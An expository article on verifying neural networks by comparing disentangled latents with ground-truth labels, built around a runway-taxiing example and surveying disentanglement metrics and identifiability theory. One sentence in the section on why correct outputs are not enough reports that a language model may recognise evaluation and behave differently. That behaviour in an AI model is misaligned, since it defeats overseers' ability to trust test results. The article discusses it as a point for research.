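# Verifying a model by checking its disentangled latent representations against ground truth

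## How labels could be used to check a model's internal state

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output. Nobody gives these numbers a meaning in advance, so an engineer can print out all of them without knowing what any of them stands for.

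Research on disentangled representations aims to build networks in which different properties of the world, such as an object's position and the lighting, show up in different intermediate numbers. Given such a network and a record of the true properties for a sample of inputs, one could check the network's internal state by comparing those numbers with the recorded values. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, makes such a check part of a proposed certification procedure. Certifiers of ordinary software can inspect a program's intermediate variables and check whether they are consistent with known facts about the problem. Valentin argues that a neural network has no intermediate variables with a known meaning, so a certifier has nothing to inspect.

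### The runway example

Valentin's example is an aircraft on a runway with a single camera. A network has to use each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset, up to 10 metres either way, and its angle to the runway, up to 15 degrees either way. The network should reject images outside those ranges. It has to handle any other variation within them, including the time of day, the choice of runway, and unanticipated objects.

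Offset, angle, time of day and location are all *factors*, meaning properties of the world that helped produce the image. Valentin calls the factors that the network must estimate "content" and all the others "style". Content and style affect the image differently. If the aircraft turns, the sidelines of the runway also turn in the image, by an amount that depends on the offset but not on the time of day. A change in the sun's angle alters the shadows and reflections on the tarmac but not the aircraft's position.

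The *encoder* is the part of the network that maps the image to a short list of numbers, and each of these numbers (or small group of them) is a *latent*. It is easy to lose the distinction between latent and factor, since people tend to say "the offset" for both. The factor is where the aircraft really is. The latent is a number that the network computed, which may or may not follow the factor. In Valentin's design the encoder produces some latents for content and others for style, and a final stage, the head, computes the estimate from the content latents alone. The head should be a simple function, preferably a linear one. With *v* for the factors, *x* for the image, *z* for the latents and *y* for the estimate, the whole chain is

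*v* → *x* → *z* → *y*

where the world makes the first step, the encoder the second and the head the third. To check the internal state is to compare *z* with *v*.

That comparison needs *ground-truth labels*, which are recorded values of the factors for particular images. The check assumes these values are correct. A flight simulator supplies exact labels without any measurement, because it sets the aircraft's position before drawing the image. For images from a real runway, someone has to measure the factors.

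Most networks have no single latent reserved for the offset, so researchers train a *probe*, a small second model that predicts the label from the first model's latents. If the probe does well, researchers usually conclude that the first model has learned information relevant to the property. However, *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the score also depends on the kind of probe and the data used to train it.

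Valentin's example has a real counterpart in TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, in which a network estimates offset and angle from a wing camera and a handwritten controller steers by the estimates. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results of an earlier team that compared TaxiNet's neurons with labels on 450 images, looking for simple rules that connect neuron values to visible features of the scene. One rule, made of three threshold conditions, detected shadows. Every test image that met the conditions contained a shadow, and the rule identified 69.2% of the images that had one. Other rules did badly. For example, only 13.5% of the images selected by the rule for "on the centreline" showed an aircraft in that position. The shadow result is more telling because TaxiNet's job was to estimate offset and angle,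 yet its neurons also carried information about shadows, which a check confined to those two content factors would have missed.

### Why correct outputs are not enough

Testing a network's estimates on new images would be simpler than checking its internal state, but it would not show which internal rule the network uses, because many rules can produce the same estimates. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use location. A rule based on shape would have passed the first test equally well, and so would one based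 on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that passes such a test but fails elsewhere a shortcut. They also describe a real pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

The same could happen on the runway if the morning recordings all came from runs left of the centreline and the afternoon recordings from runs to the right. A network could then roughly estimate the offset from the light alone, and test images from the same recordings would not reveal that it was doing so.

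In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in about 4,000 simulations with random starting positions, weather and times of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Performance was especially erratic on clear afternoons. The team suspected the aircraft's shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

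Testing from the outside partly succeeded here. The team could trace the fault because time of day and cloud were among the few conditions they had chosen to vary. A runway intersection also caused problems for the network, and retraining on a broader set of images fixed the problems with clouds and time of day but not the one with the intersection. Nobody can vary every style factor, and Valentin's problem expressly allows for factors that nobody can define beforehand. Evidence about the internal state would be useful because it might extend to conditions that no one has tried.

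A case outside aviation shows more clearly how far a model's internal state can be from what its outputs suggest. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions for orbits it had not seen reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows directly from the masses and the distance between the bodies. These predictions were poor. A search for a formula that fit them produced a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. The same search produced Newton's law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses and positions. This evidence is indirect, because further training alters the network and shows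 what it readily learns, which may differ from what its latents held before. Still, it seems unlikely that the near-perfect orbit predictions relied on a Newtonian internal state.

Language models pose a problem that runway cameras do not. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a model may recognise when it is being evaluated and behave differently, so even a broad set of correct outputs is weak evidence of how it will act in use.

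### Three senses of verification

People who claim to have verified a network's internal state may have made quite different checks. The least demanding is a statistical test, which runs the encoder over labelled images and measures how closely each latent follows its factor. Valentin does this by fitting linear models between the two. A good result shows that the latent and the factor vary together over images like those in the sample, but not that the rest of the network depends on the latent. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning in language models, describes how information may be present in the computation although the model never uses it.

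An intervention tests for that dependence. One could set the offset latent to the value it normally takes when the aircraft is three metres left of the line, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the steering changes as it should for that position. Fremont and colleagues did a similar test at a later stage, on the network's estimates. They reran the failed runs with the true offset and angle in place of those estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the controller was sound and the fault was in the network.

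In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place these kinds of evidence on a ladder, with associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions above them, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case at the top. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. Even when an intervention on a latent changes the steering, the result holds only for the conditions tested, and another route through the network may carry the same information.

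Mathematical proof is the third sense, and the only one that covers a whole range of inputs at once. Offset and angle suit it better than pixels because a range of offsets is easy to specify, while nobody knows how to specify the set of all pixel patterns that look like a runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem with a second network that generates a small runway image from an offset, an angle and two random numbers. By joining it to a taxiing network, they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the second network can generate. The proof does not cover real images that the second network cannot generate.

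### Valentin's argument and its premises

Valentin's own tests are statistical, and the argument based on them has two conditions. First, the content latents must recover the content factors in a way that preserves distances, so that positions far apart on the runway give latents that are also far apart. Second, the content latents must contain no information about anything except content. Valentin concludes that if both conditions hold, it is "very unlikely for the model to rely on spurious correlations".

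In the ideal case, the head receives only the content latents, and these depend only on offset and angle. Two images with the same offset and angle then produce the same latents, and so the same estimate, even if one shows a runway at noon and the other a different runway at dusk. Brightness may still correlate with offset by chance in the training data, but the brightness of a new image cannot affect the estimate because the content latents do not depend on it.

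Real latents will fall short of this, and Valentin does not quantify "very unlikely". The second condition is harder to establish. Testing whether a content latent carries information about the time of day requires labels for the time of day, and every other style factor needs its own labels too. A factor that nobody labelled could still shift the offset latent. The thesis proposes a network meant to satisfy the conditions, but Valentin acknowledges in the conclusion that there was no empirical evidence yet of how well it works or whether it passes the tests. Later work on landing by Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, focuses instead on calibrated uncertainty estimates and on rejecting faulty outputs while the system runs.

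The two conditions also combine several claims, each of which could be false on its own. The argument needs six premises once we state those claims separately and extend it to networks without Valentin's special head.

1. It is possible to separate the factors. Offset and angle vary independently enough, of each other and of style, for a separate latent for each to make sense.
2. Training can recover them. Some procedure yields an encoder whose latents follow the intended factors and not some mixture of them.
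3. Labelled data can show that this has happened.
4. Each latent carries no information beyond the factor whose name it bears.
5. The rest of the network uses each latent as labelled, so that it treats the offset latent as an offset.
6. The labels are right, and they stay right in the conditions where the network will work.

Valentin assumes the first premise and parts of the sixth. The thesis assumes that offset and angle are independent of each other and of all style factors, that the training images cover the full range of offset and angle, and that every image has one true answer. An image with two adjacent runways would break the last assumption, because it would be unclear which runway the label refers to. Independence holds if someone samples positions at random in a simulator, but in operation, a controller that keeps steering the aircraft back to the centreline will tend to make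 offset and angle correlated.

A latent can satisfy one of premises 3 and 4 without satisfying the other, although the two are easy to confuse. For example, an offset latent might track the true offset closely but also shift by the equivalent of 20 centimetres whenever a shadow crosses the picture. Over a range of 20 metres, its agreement with the labels would look excellent even though the estimate depended on the shadow.

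The fifth premise needs little extra support in Valentin's design, because the head is simple and sees only the content latents. In a language model, thousands of latents feed into many later layers, and a probe that correctly reads a concept from one layer does not show what the later layers do with it. Vafa and colleagues make the related point that when several descriptions of the world can be read from the same latents, a probe cannot show which one the model is using.

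## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

The first premise is that each factor can have a latent of its own. Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*, note that "disentanglement" has no uniform definition. Many of the definitions in use center on three properties, which two teams worked out independently. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, called them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, called nearly the same properties modularity, compactness and explicitness. Because "disentanglement" also names the whole idea, the clearest set of names is modularity, completeness and explicitness.

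### Modularity, completeness and explicitness

A representation is *modular* if each latent carries information about at most one factor. It is *complete* if a single latent carries everything the representation holds about a given factor. It is *explicit* if a simple function, usually a linear one, recovers each factor from the latents.

Some made-up encoders for the runway show how one of these can hold without another. Let *a* be the offset in metres, positive to the right, and *b* the angle in degrees.

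| Latents | Modular | Complete | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*a*; −*b* | yes | yes | yes |
| *a* + *b*; *a* − *b* | no | no | yes |
| metres right of the line; metres left of the line; *b* | yes | no | yes |
| 100*a* + *b* (whole metres and degrees) | no | yes | no |
| *a* and *b*, each with its range cut into strips and shuffled | yes | yes | no |

In the second encoder, both latents mix offset with angle, yet half their sum is exactly the offset. The fourth encoder packs both factors into one latent. For an aircraft 3 metres to the right at −7 degrees, the latent is 293. Rounding to the nearest hundred gives 300, which encodes the offset, and the remainder of −7 is the angle. No linear function of the latent recovers the angle. In the last encoder, positions a few centimetres apart can produce very different values. If the third encoder's left, right and angle latents were each shuffled,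 only modularity would still hold.

The second encoder would work well in Valentin's design, since a linear head can undo the mixing. A probe that uses both latents would also predict the offset without error. But neither latent alone matches the offset label, so a person who wanted to inspect "the offset latent" would not find one.

Completeness is the most disputed of the three. Ridgeway and Mozer accept that it makes a representation easier to interpret but would leave it out of the definition. They argue that some factors are more naturally expressed by several numbers, and that forcing a network to find the most compact code can trap its training in a poor solution. Without completeness, one can still check a representation against labels by comparing a group of latents with a single label. This comparison is harder when nobody knows in advance which latents belong to the group.

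Language models seem to be in that position. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two small models with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of latents, few of them active at once. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents responded to only one of these concepts, but a probe generally needed about ten latents before its performance on a concept levelled off. So modularity was high and completeness was low, even though the sentences were artificial and had only four labelled concepts.

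### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams turned their three properties into scores, called the DCI scores. They train a probe to predict each factor from all the latents, then measure each latent's importance to the prediction. For a linear probe, a latent's importance is the absolute value of its weight, after all latents are scaled to the same spread. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the latent.

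Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the importance of latent *i* for predicting factor *j*, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. There are *L* latents and *K* factors. To score a latent's modularity, one first divides its importances by their total:

*P*ᵢⱼ = *R*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *R*ᵢₖ

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log *P*ᵢⱼ / log *K*

The sum in the second line is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the importance spreads over the factors. Dividing by log *K* keeps the score between 0 and 1. Completeness applies the same idea to one factor and all the latents:

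*C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ / log *L*

With two factors, the logarithms are to base 2. For a latent with importances 0.9 for offset and 0.1 for angle, the two terms are 0.9 × (−0.152) = −0.137 and 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.332, so *D*ᵢ = 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53. A latent with importances 0.5 and 0.5 has the terms −0.5 and −0.5, and scores 0. The score falls steeply at first, from 1 to 0.92 when a hundredth of the importance is on a second factor, and to 0.53 when a tenth is. A *D* of 0.53 therefore does not mean that 53% of the latent's importance is on the main factor, since the share in this example is 90%.

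The encoder with separate latents for left and right shows the difference between the two scores. Suppose the probe gives each of these latents an importance of 0.5 for the offset and 0 for the angle. Each latent concerns only one factor, so both have a *D*ᵢ of 1. With three latents in total, the offset has a completeness of 1 − log 2 / log 3, or 0.37. The angle has a completeness of 1, so the average completeness is 0.68. The overall *D* is also an average, but it weights each latent by its share of the total importance, so latents with zero importance do not count.

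Neither *D* nor *C* measures probe accuracy. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed this in *DCI-ES* (2022) using robot-arm images labelled for seven factors. They made one artificial representation by adding noise to the labels and another by blending all seven labels almost equally into every latent. With a neural network as the probe, the noisy labels scored 0.97 for both *D* and *C* but 0.89 for informativeness, which is one minus the prediction error. The blend scored 1.0 for informativeness but only 0.13 for *D* and 0.22 for *C*. The blend would therefore look better on probe accuracy alone, even though none of its latents represents a single factor.

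Informativeness also differs from explicitness, which concerns how complex a probe must be to reach its best accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues measure explicitness by training probes of increasing capacity and recording how quickly the error falls. The blend scored the full 1.0 for explicitness with neural network probes, the simplest of which was linear, but only 0.72 with random forests, which split on one latent at a time. Explicitness therefore depends on the kind of model that uses the representation, which in Valentin's design is the linear head.

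Modularity alone is also a weak requirement. Ridgeway and Mozer point out that their modularity score does not measure whether every factor is well represented. For example, an encoder that encoded the angle but not the offset would be perfectly modular.

### Disentanglement as a matter of transformations

DCI needs only labelled examples, with no record of how the latents respond when one property changes. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from such changes. Its example is a small grid containing one object. The object can move horizontally or vertically, wrapping around at the edges, and its colour can step around a colour wheel. Each kind of change alters only one property.

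Let *w* be a state of this world, *g* a change to it, and *f* the whole path from the world through the image to the latents. The definition requires that each change in the world has a counterpart among the latents:

*f*(*g* · *w*) = *g* · *f*(*w*)

Encoding an image after the object moves must give the same latent values as encoding the original image and then applying the matching change to its latents. The latents must also divide into groups so that horizontal moves alter only one group, vertical moves only another, and colour changes only a third. For example, turning an aircraft on the runway by five degrees should change only the angle latents.

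Higgins and colleagues allow a group to contain any number of latents, so the colour group might hold one number for hue or three for red, green and blue. Their definition does not require the changes to act linearly on the latents, though a stricter version does. The basic definition still requires modularity at the level of groups, but completeness and linear explicitness are optional.

Under this definition, whether an encoder counts as disentangled depends on how one divides up the changes. If one treats position as a single property, an encoder can mix horizontal and vertical position within the position group and still count as disentangled. The same encoder fails if one treats the two directions as separate properties. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" division but leave open how to find it. Training does not reliably find it either. *Challenging Common Assumptions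 in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning disentangled latents without labels is impossible unless one builds in assumptions about both the model and the data.

### Correlated factors

Neither disentanglement nor statistical independence of the latents implies the other. Suppose offset and angle were independent, had the same spread after rescaling, and each followed a bell curve. Their sum and difference would then also be independent, so an encoder with the sum as one latent and the difference as the other would have independent latents but no modularity. Eastwood and Williams mention this type of case as a limit of their scores, because nothing in the data favors the original pair over the mixed one.

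If a controller's steering makes offset and angle correlated, latents that track them accurately will be correlated too. Forcing the latents to be independent would make them less accurate.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, deal with this by defining disentanglement in terms of interventions. Factors are disentangled if forcing one to a new value leaves the others unchanged, even if a common cause makes them correlated in the data. A latent is disentangled if it doesn't change when its own factor is held fixed and all the others are forced to new values. A simulator can place the aircraft at any offset and any angle, so those two factors meet the definition however the controller behaves. Valentin's assumption that they are statistically independent is stronger than the first premise needs. The correlation still matters in practice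 because recordings of a well-steered aircraft contain few of the unusual combinations of offset and angle that would reveal a latent that mixes the two.

### Alignment with a person's concepts

In the shuffled encoder from the table, latents and factors correspond one to one, but nobody could tell where the aircraft is by looking at the offset latent. Marconato and colleagues use a similar shuffle to argue that disentanglement is not enough for interpretability, which they define as *alignment* between a model's latents and the concepts of a particular human observer.

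The concepts people use to understand an input may differ from the factors that produced it. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people notice only that it is red. The right concepts also depend on the audience. An explanation for a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial", which a patient may not understand.

To make this precise, the three researchers imagine an observer with a set of knobs, one for each factor, and a display of the latents. The observer turns the offset knob and watches. If a latent responds to this knob and no other, and moves steadily in one direction as the knob turns, the observer can safely give it the name "offset". In symbols, an aligned latent has the form

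*z*ⱼ = μⱼ(*v*, *n*ⱼ)

where *v* is a single factor, *n*ⱼ is independent noise, and the average value of μⱼ either always rises or always falls as *v* increases. Marconato and colleagues prove that the dependence on a single factor is equivalent to disentanglement in their sense. The steady rise or fall is an extra demand, so alignment is strictly stronger. Several latents may follow the same factor, which means that alignment does not require completeness.

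*Glance Nets* (2022), by the same team, introduced an earlier version of this definition and a type of image classifier. A GlanceNet divides its latents into two sets, much as Valentin does with content and style. One set learns from concept labels and is the only input to the final classifier, while the other only helps reconstruct the image. The network also rejects images that it reconstructs badly or that fall far from its training classes, because labels on familiar images do not determine how the latents behave on unfamiliar ones. Concept bottleneck models predict labelled concepts and then derive their answer from them. In the team's experiments, GlanceNets were about as accurate as these models and achieved better alignment.

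The team measured alignment with the linear form of DCI. A high score is good evidence of alignment, because a straight line always rises or always falls. A low score is harder to interpret, because a linear probe will poorly fit a latent equal to the cube of the offset, even though that latent is aligned.

A label records an annotator's concept, so a latent that aligns with the labels matches that annotator's concept. This hardly matters for an offset in metres, which everyone measures in the same way. But two careful annotators may have different concepts of a sentence's sentiment, and a latent can align with only one of them.

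### An angle that needs two numbers

The runway angle stays within 15 degrees either way, so one number represents it well. A compass heading is harder to represent this way because headings of 359 and 1 degree are almost the same, but a latent that runs from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends. Any single latent that gives each heading its own value must have a jump somewhere. The usual remedy is to use two latents, the sine and the cosine of the heading. Ridgeway and Mozer cite this remedy in their case against completeness.

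Networks tend to learn this solution without being explicitly trained to. Eastwood and Williams trained several on images of a teapot seen from all sides and found latents that resembled the sine and cosine of the viewing direction. But the network that Higgins and colleagues trained on the grid world put each position on a straight line, so its latents did not capture that opposite edges meet.

Whether sine and cosine count as disentangled depends on the definition. They are modular, because each depends only on the heading, but they are not complete, because 30 and 150 degrees have the same sine and only the cosine distinguishes them. Whether they are explicit depends on the label's format. No linear function converts the pair into degrees, but the match is trivial if the label is also a sine and a cosine. The Higgins definition accepts the pair as one group, and so does its stricter linear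 version, because turning by a fixed amount is a linear operation on the two numbers. The pair fails the basic form of alignment, because the sine both rises and falls over a full turn. Marconato and colleagues therefore also define alignment for blocks of latents, where an observer names the block as a whole.

Orientation in three dimensions cannot be split into separate latents for each axis, even in principle, at least under the Higgins definition. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order, so rotations about all three axes must share one group of latents. This limit applies to an aircraft in flight but not to a taxiing aircraft, which turns about only one axis.

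### When more than one list of factors is correct

All these definitions take a list of factors as given. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, use a simple electrical circuit to show that the list itself may be open to choice. Current flows through a resistor, and instruments measure the ambient temperature *T*, the resistance *R*, the current *I* and the voltage *V*. Two laws connect them:

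*R* = *R*₀(1 + α(*T* − *T*₀))

*V* = *IR*

Here *R*₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature *T*₀, and α describes how strongly the material's resistance responds to temperature. Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 °C and α is 0.004 per degree. At 45 °C the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes requires 11 volts. The temperature and the current determine the resistance and the voltage, so the four measurable quantities have only two degrees of freedom.

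The link between this resistor's temperature and its resistance differs from a correlation, because nobody can change the temperature and keep the resistance the same. If a thermostat made current and temperature rise together, one could still disconnect it and set them separately. Strictly by the definition, a latent that follows the resistance perfectly violates modularity on the four-item list, because it also carries complete information about the temperature. The list is at fault here, since it counts temperature and resistance as separate factors.

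Joshi, Saulus and colleagues conclude that an encoder with latents for all four quantities and one with latents for only temperature and current can be equally correct. Which is preferable depends on the task and cannot be determined from the latents alone. Voltage and current also determine the other two quantities, as long as some current flows. A voltage latent therefore matches a single factor exactly if the chosen factors are voltage and current, but mixes two factors if they are temperature and current.

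The runway has the same ambiguity once runways differ in width. One engineer might list the aircraft's offset and the runway's width as factors, and another the distances to the left and right edges. Each list can be calculated from the other. Suppose an encoder has one latent for each edge distance, and the offsets are symmetric about the centerline at every width. Its *D* score is 1 against the second engineer's labels but 0 against the first's, because a linear probe has to use both latents equally to recover either offset or width.

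## Why data alone cannot recover the intended factors

The second premise of the argument is that if everyone agrees on the list of factors for the runway, training can produce an encoder whose latents follow them. No training method can guarantee this if several different encoders fit the data equally well. *Identifiability* means that the data and the model's assumptions together determine the latents, up to a stated set of harmless changes.

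### Three grades of identifiability

Let *h* be the whole path from the factors to the latents, so that *z* = *h*(*v*). Unlabelled images do not show whether offset or angle comes first, or whether the unit is metres or feet, so no theorem about them can guarantee that the latents equal the factors exactly. An identifiability theorem instead proves that *h* belongs to a certain class of functions. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues describe three standard classes, all for encoders with as many latents as factors.

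The best of the three is recovery up to reordering and rescaling. If *a* is the offset in metres and *b* is the angle in degrees, the latents might be −0.5*b* and 2*a*. A verifier then needs labels only to match each latent to its factor and find its scale. After that, the verifier can calculate the offset in metres from a single latent, anywhere in the range the theorem covers.

A weaker grade allows a separate distortion of each factor, as long as it is smooth and invertible. For example, the offset latent might be *a*³. Modularity is still perfect, and because such a function always rises or always falls, the latent shows which of two aircraft is further to the right. But Valentin's first condition requires the latent to preserve distances, and *a*³ does not. Moving from 1 to 2 metres changes it by 7, while moving from 9 to 10 metres changes it by 271. To convert the latent into metres,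 a verifier needs labelled images from across the whole range.

The remaining grade is recovery up to an invertible linear mix, where the latents might be *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* instead of *a* and *b*. A verifier can then establish that the encoder has the information, but cannot usefully check a single latent against a label. Valentin's linear head could still use these latents, but it could not convert a latent equal to *a*³ back into metres.

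### Two simulators that make the same images

Take two independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They could be offset and angle after rescaling. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

*u*₁ = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/√2

*u*₂ = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√2

The joint density of the factors is proportional to exp(−(*v*₁² + *v*₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so the rotated pair has the same distribution as the original pair, two independent standard normals.

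Let *g* be the function that draws an image from *v*, and let *g*′ be the function that rotates *u* back by 45 degrees and then applies *g*. Suppose one simulator picks *v* at random and applies *g*, while another picks *u* at random from the same bell curves and applies *g*′. They produce the same images with the same frequencies, but the true factors are *v* in the first and *u* in the second. An encoder that recovers *v* is right about the first simulator and wrong about the second, and there is no way to tell from the images which simulator made them. Collecting more images does not help, because the two distributions are identical.

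The difference matters when reading the latents, because a change in one factor can change both latents in *u*. For example, an aircraft at *v* = (1, 0) has *u* = (0.71, 0.71). If only its angle changes, giving *v* = (1, 1), then *u* becomes (0, 1.41).

Data alone can fail to identify the intended factors even when they do not follow bell curves, because a neural network can mix them nonlinearly. Classical theory shows how to recover independent factors from a linear mix if they do not follow bell curves. For example, if offset and angle were spread evenly over their ranges, the possible pairs would fill a rectangle, and a rotation would tilt the rectangle, making the mix detectable.

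### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues extended the rotation to independent factors with any distribution that has a density. Their proof builds the mixed latents in five steps.

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value from a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate these values so that each new value depends on all the old ones.
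4. Turn the results back into percentiles.
5. Turn the percentiles back into the original units.

Suppose offsets are spread evenly between −10 and 10 metres and angles between −15 and 15 degrees. An aircraft 5 metres to the right and pointing straight ahead is at percentiles 0.75 and 0.5, which correspond to normal values of 0.67 and 0. Rotating this pair of values by 45 degrees gives 0.48 and 0.48. Both are at percentile 0.68, which converts back to 3.7 metres and 5.5 degrees. If the aircraft turns to 7.5 degrees, the same steps give 0 metres and 9.9 degrees, so the false offset drops to zero although the aircraft is still 5 metres to the right. Over all aircraft, however, the false offsets and angles are independent and evenly spread over the correct ranges.

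The theorem states that for two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* such that *f*(*v*) has the same distribution as *v*, and yet

∂*f*ᵢ/∂*v*ⱼ ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, almost everywhere.

Every mixed latent responds to every factor. A method given only images must therefore produce entangled latents for at least one of two worlds that it cannot distinguish. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. They noted that earlier work on separating mixed signals had reached similar conclusions. Their main addition was to construct completely mixed latents explicitly.

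So unlabelled images alone cannot justify the second premise, even if the model reconstructs them perfectly. Justifying it also requires assumptions that are true of the data.

### Twelve thousand models without labels

Practical methods build in assumptions, and Locatello and colleagues tested how well these work. They trained variational autoencoders on unlabelled images. In these networks, an encoder turns each image into a few noisy latents, and a decoder redraws the image from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises latents that stray from independent standard normal distributions. As the rotation shows, latents can match that target overall and still mix the intended factors.

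The study compared six variants, which mostly differ in how they penalise the latents. The team trained each variant with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven data sets, producing more than 12,000 models. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The images showed simple shapes, cars, toys and rendered scenes, all with known factors. Three of the data sets were the simple shapes with added colour, noise or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

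The team scored every model on six measures of disentanglement, including the *D* score. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. In many cases, a model with a bad setting outscored one with a good setting because it had a better seed.

Some of the models were well disentangled, but the team found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Reconstruction error and other unsupervised measures did not consistently track disentanglement. Settings that had scored best on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials on another, little better than chance. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, added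 photographs of a real robot arm, and again found 37% and 59%.

All the models used the same network architecture, and the team fixed the six penalty strengths in advance. Better tuning might have made some methods stand out more. But tuning for disentanglement requires a way to measure it, and every measure in the study required labels or control over the true factors.

### A few labels

Labels distinguish between the two simulators because they record the factors directly. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) investigated how many labels are enough in practice by training more than 52,000 models on four of the data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labels covered between 0.01% and 0.5% of a data set.

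One approach was to train many models without labels and use the labels only to choose among them. With 100 labels, the *D* score ranked the models in much the same order as tests on 10,000 other images did. Another approach was to also use most of the labels in training, pushing one chosen latent towards each labelled factor. With 100 labels, this did better than the first approach in 70.5% of trials.

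Training on crude labels still gave the better result in 64.8% of trials when the labels distinguished at most five values per factor, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When only two factors had labels, 100 labelled images were no more useful for training than for choosing a model. On the toy images, encoders trained only on the labelled images did worse than those that also learned from the unlabelled ones.

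This remedy assumes that someone knows the factors and can recognise them in an image. The evidence for it comes from experiments on artificial images whose factors varied independently. Choosing a model is also easier than verifying one. A hundred labels may be enough to tell which of two encoders is better, but not whether the better one is good enough. *D* scores on the toy images remained low even for good methods.

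### Pairs of images

Recovery is also possible without any recorded values if the images come in pairs that share some of their factors. For example, two images might show aircraft at the same offset but different angles, *v* = (1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1). Only one latent differs between them in an unmixed encoder, while both differ in the rotated encoder. Training a model to keep at least one latent the same within each pair can therefore rule out the rotation.

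In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem based on this idea. If we know how many factors differ within each pair, but not which ones, then every model that reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors, though it may reorder them and distort each one separately. The theorem assumes unlimited data, independent and continuous factors, and a smooth, invertible mapping from factors to image.

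It also assumes that the set of shared factors varies enough between pairs to single out each factor. If every pair shared offset and angle and differed only in light, the model could separate light from the other two but might mix offset with angle. Adding pairs that share offset and light but differ in angle would fix this, since offset is the only factor that both kinds of pair share.

In the experiments, the number of differing factors was random and the method had to estimate it. The table gives the median *D* scores for the best of six methods that learned from single images and for the team's main method, which learned from pairs.

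| Images | Single images | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scenes | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Cars | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Simple shapes | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Real robot arm | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Toys | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Recovery was nearly complete only for the rendered scenes, and pairs hardly helped with the toys. The theorem's conditions do not hold exactly in any of these cases, because the data are finite and the trained model does not match the distribution perfectly.

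One can also specify which factor differs. When exactly one factor differed, this information generally improved the scores. When other factors had changed too, a method that relied on this information did worse than one that inferred the changes. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a theory of when such partial information guarantees disentanglement. The theory covers labels for some of the factors, pairs that match in a given factor, and pairs ranked by a factor, such as which of two aircraft is further to the right.

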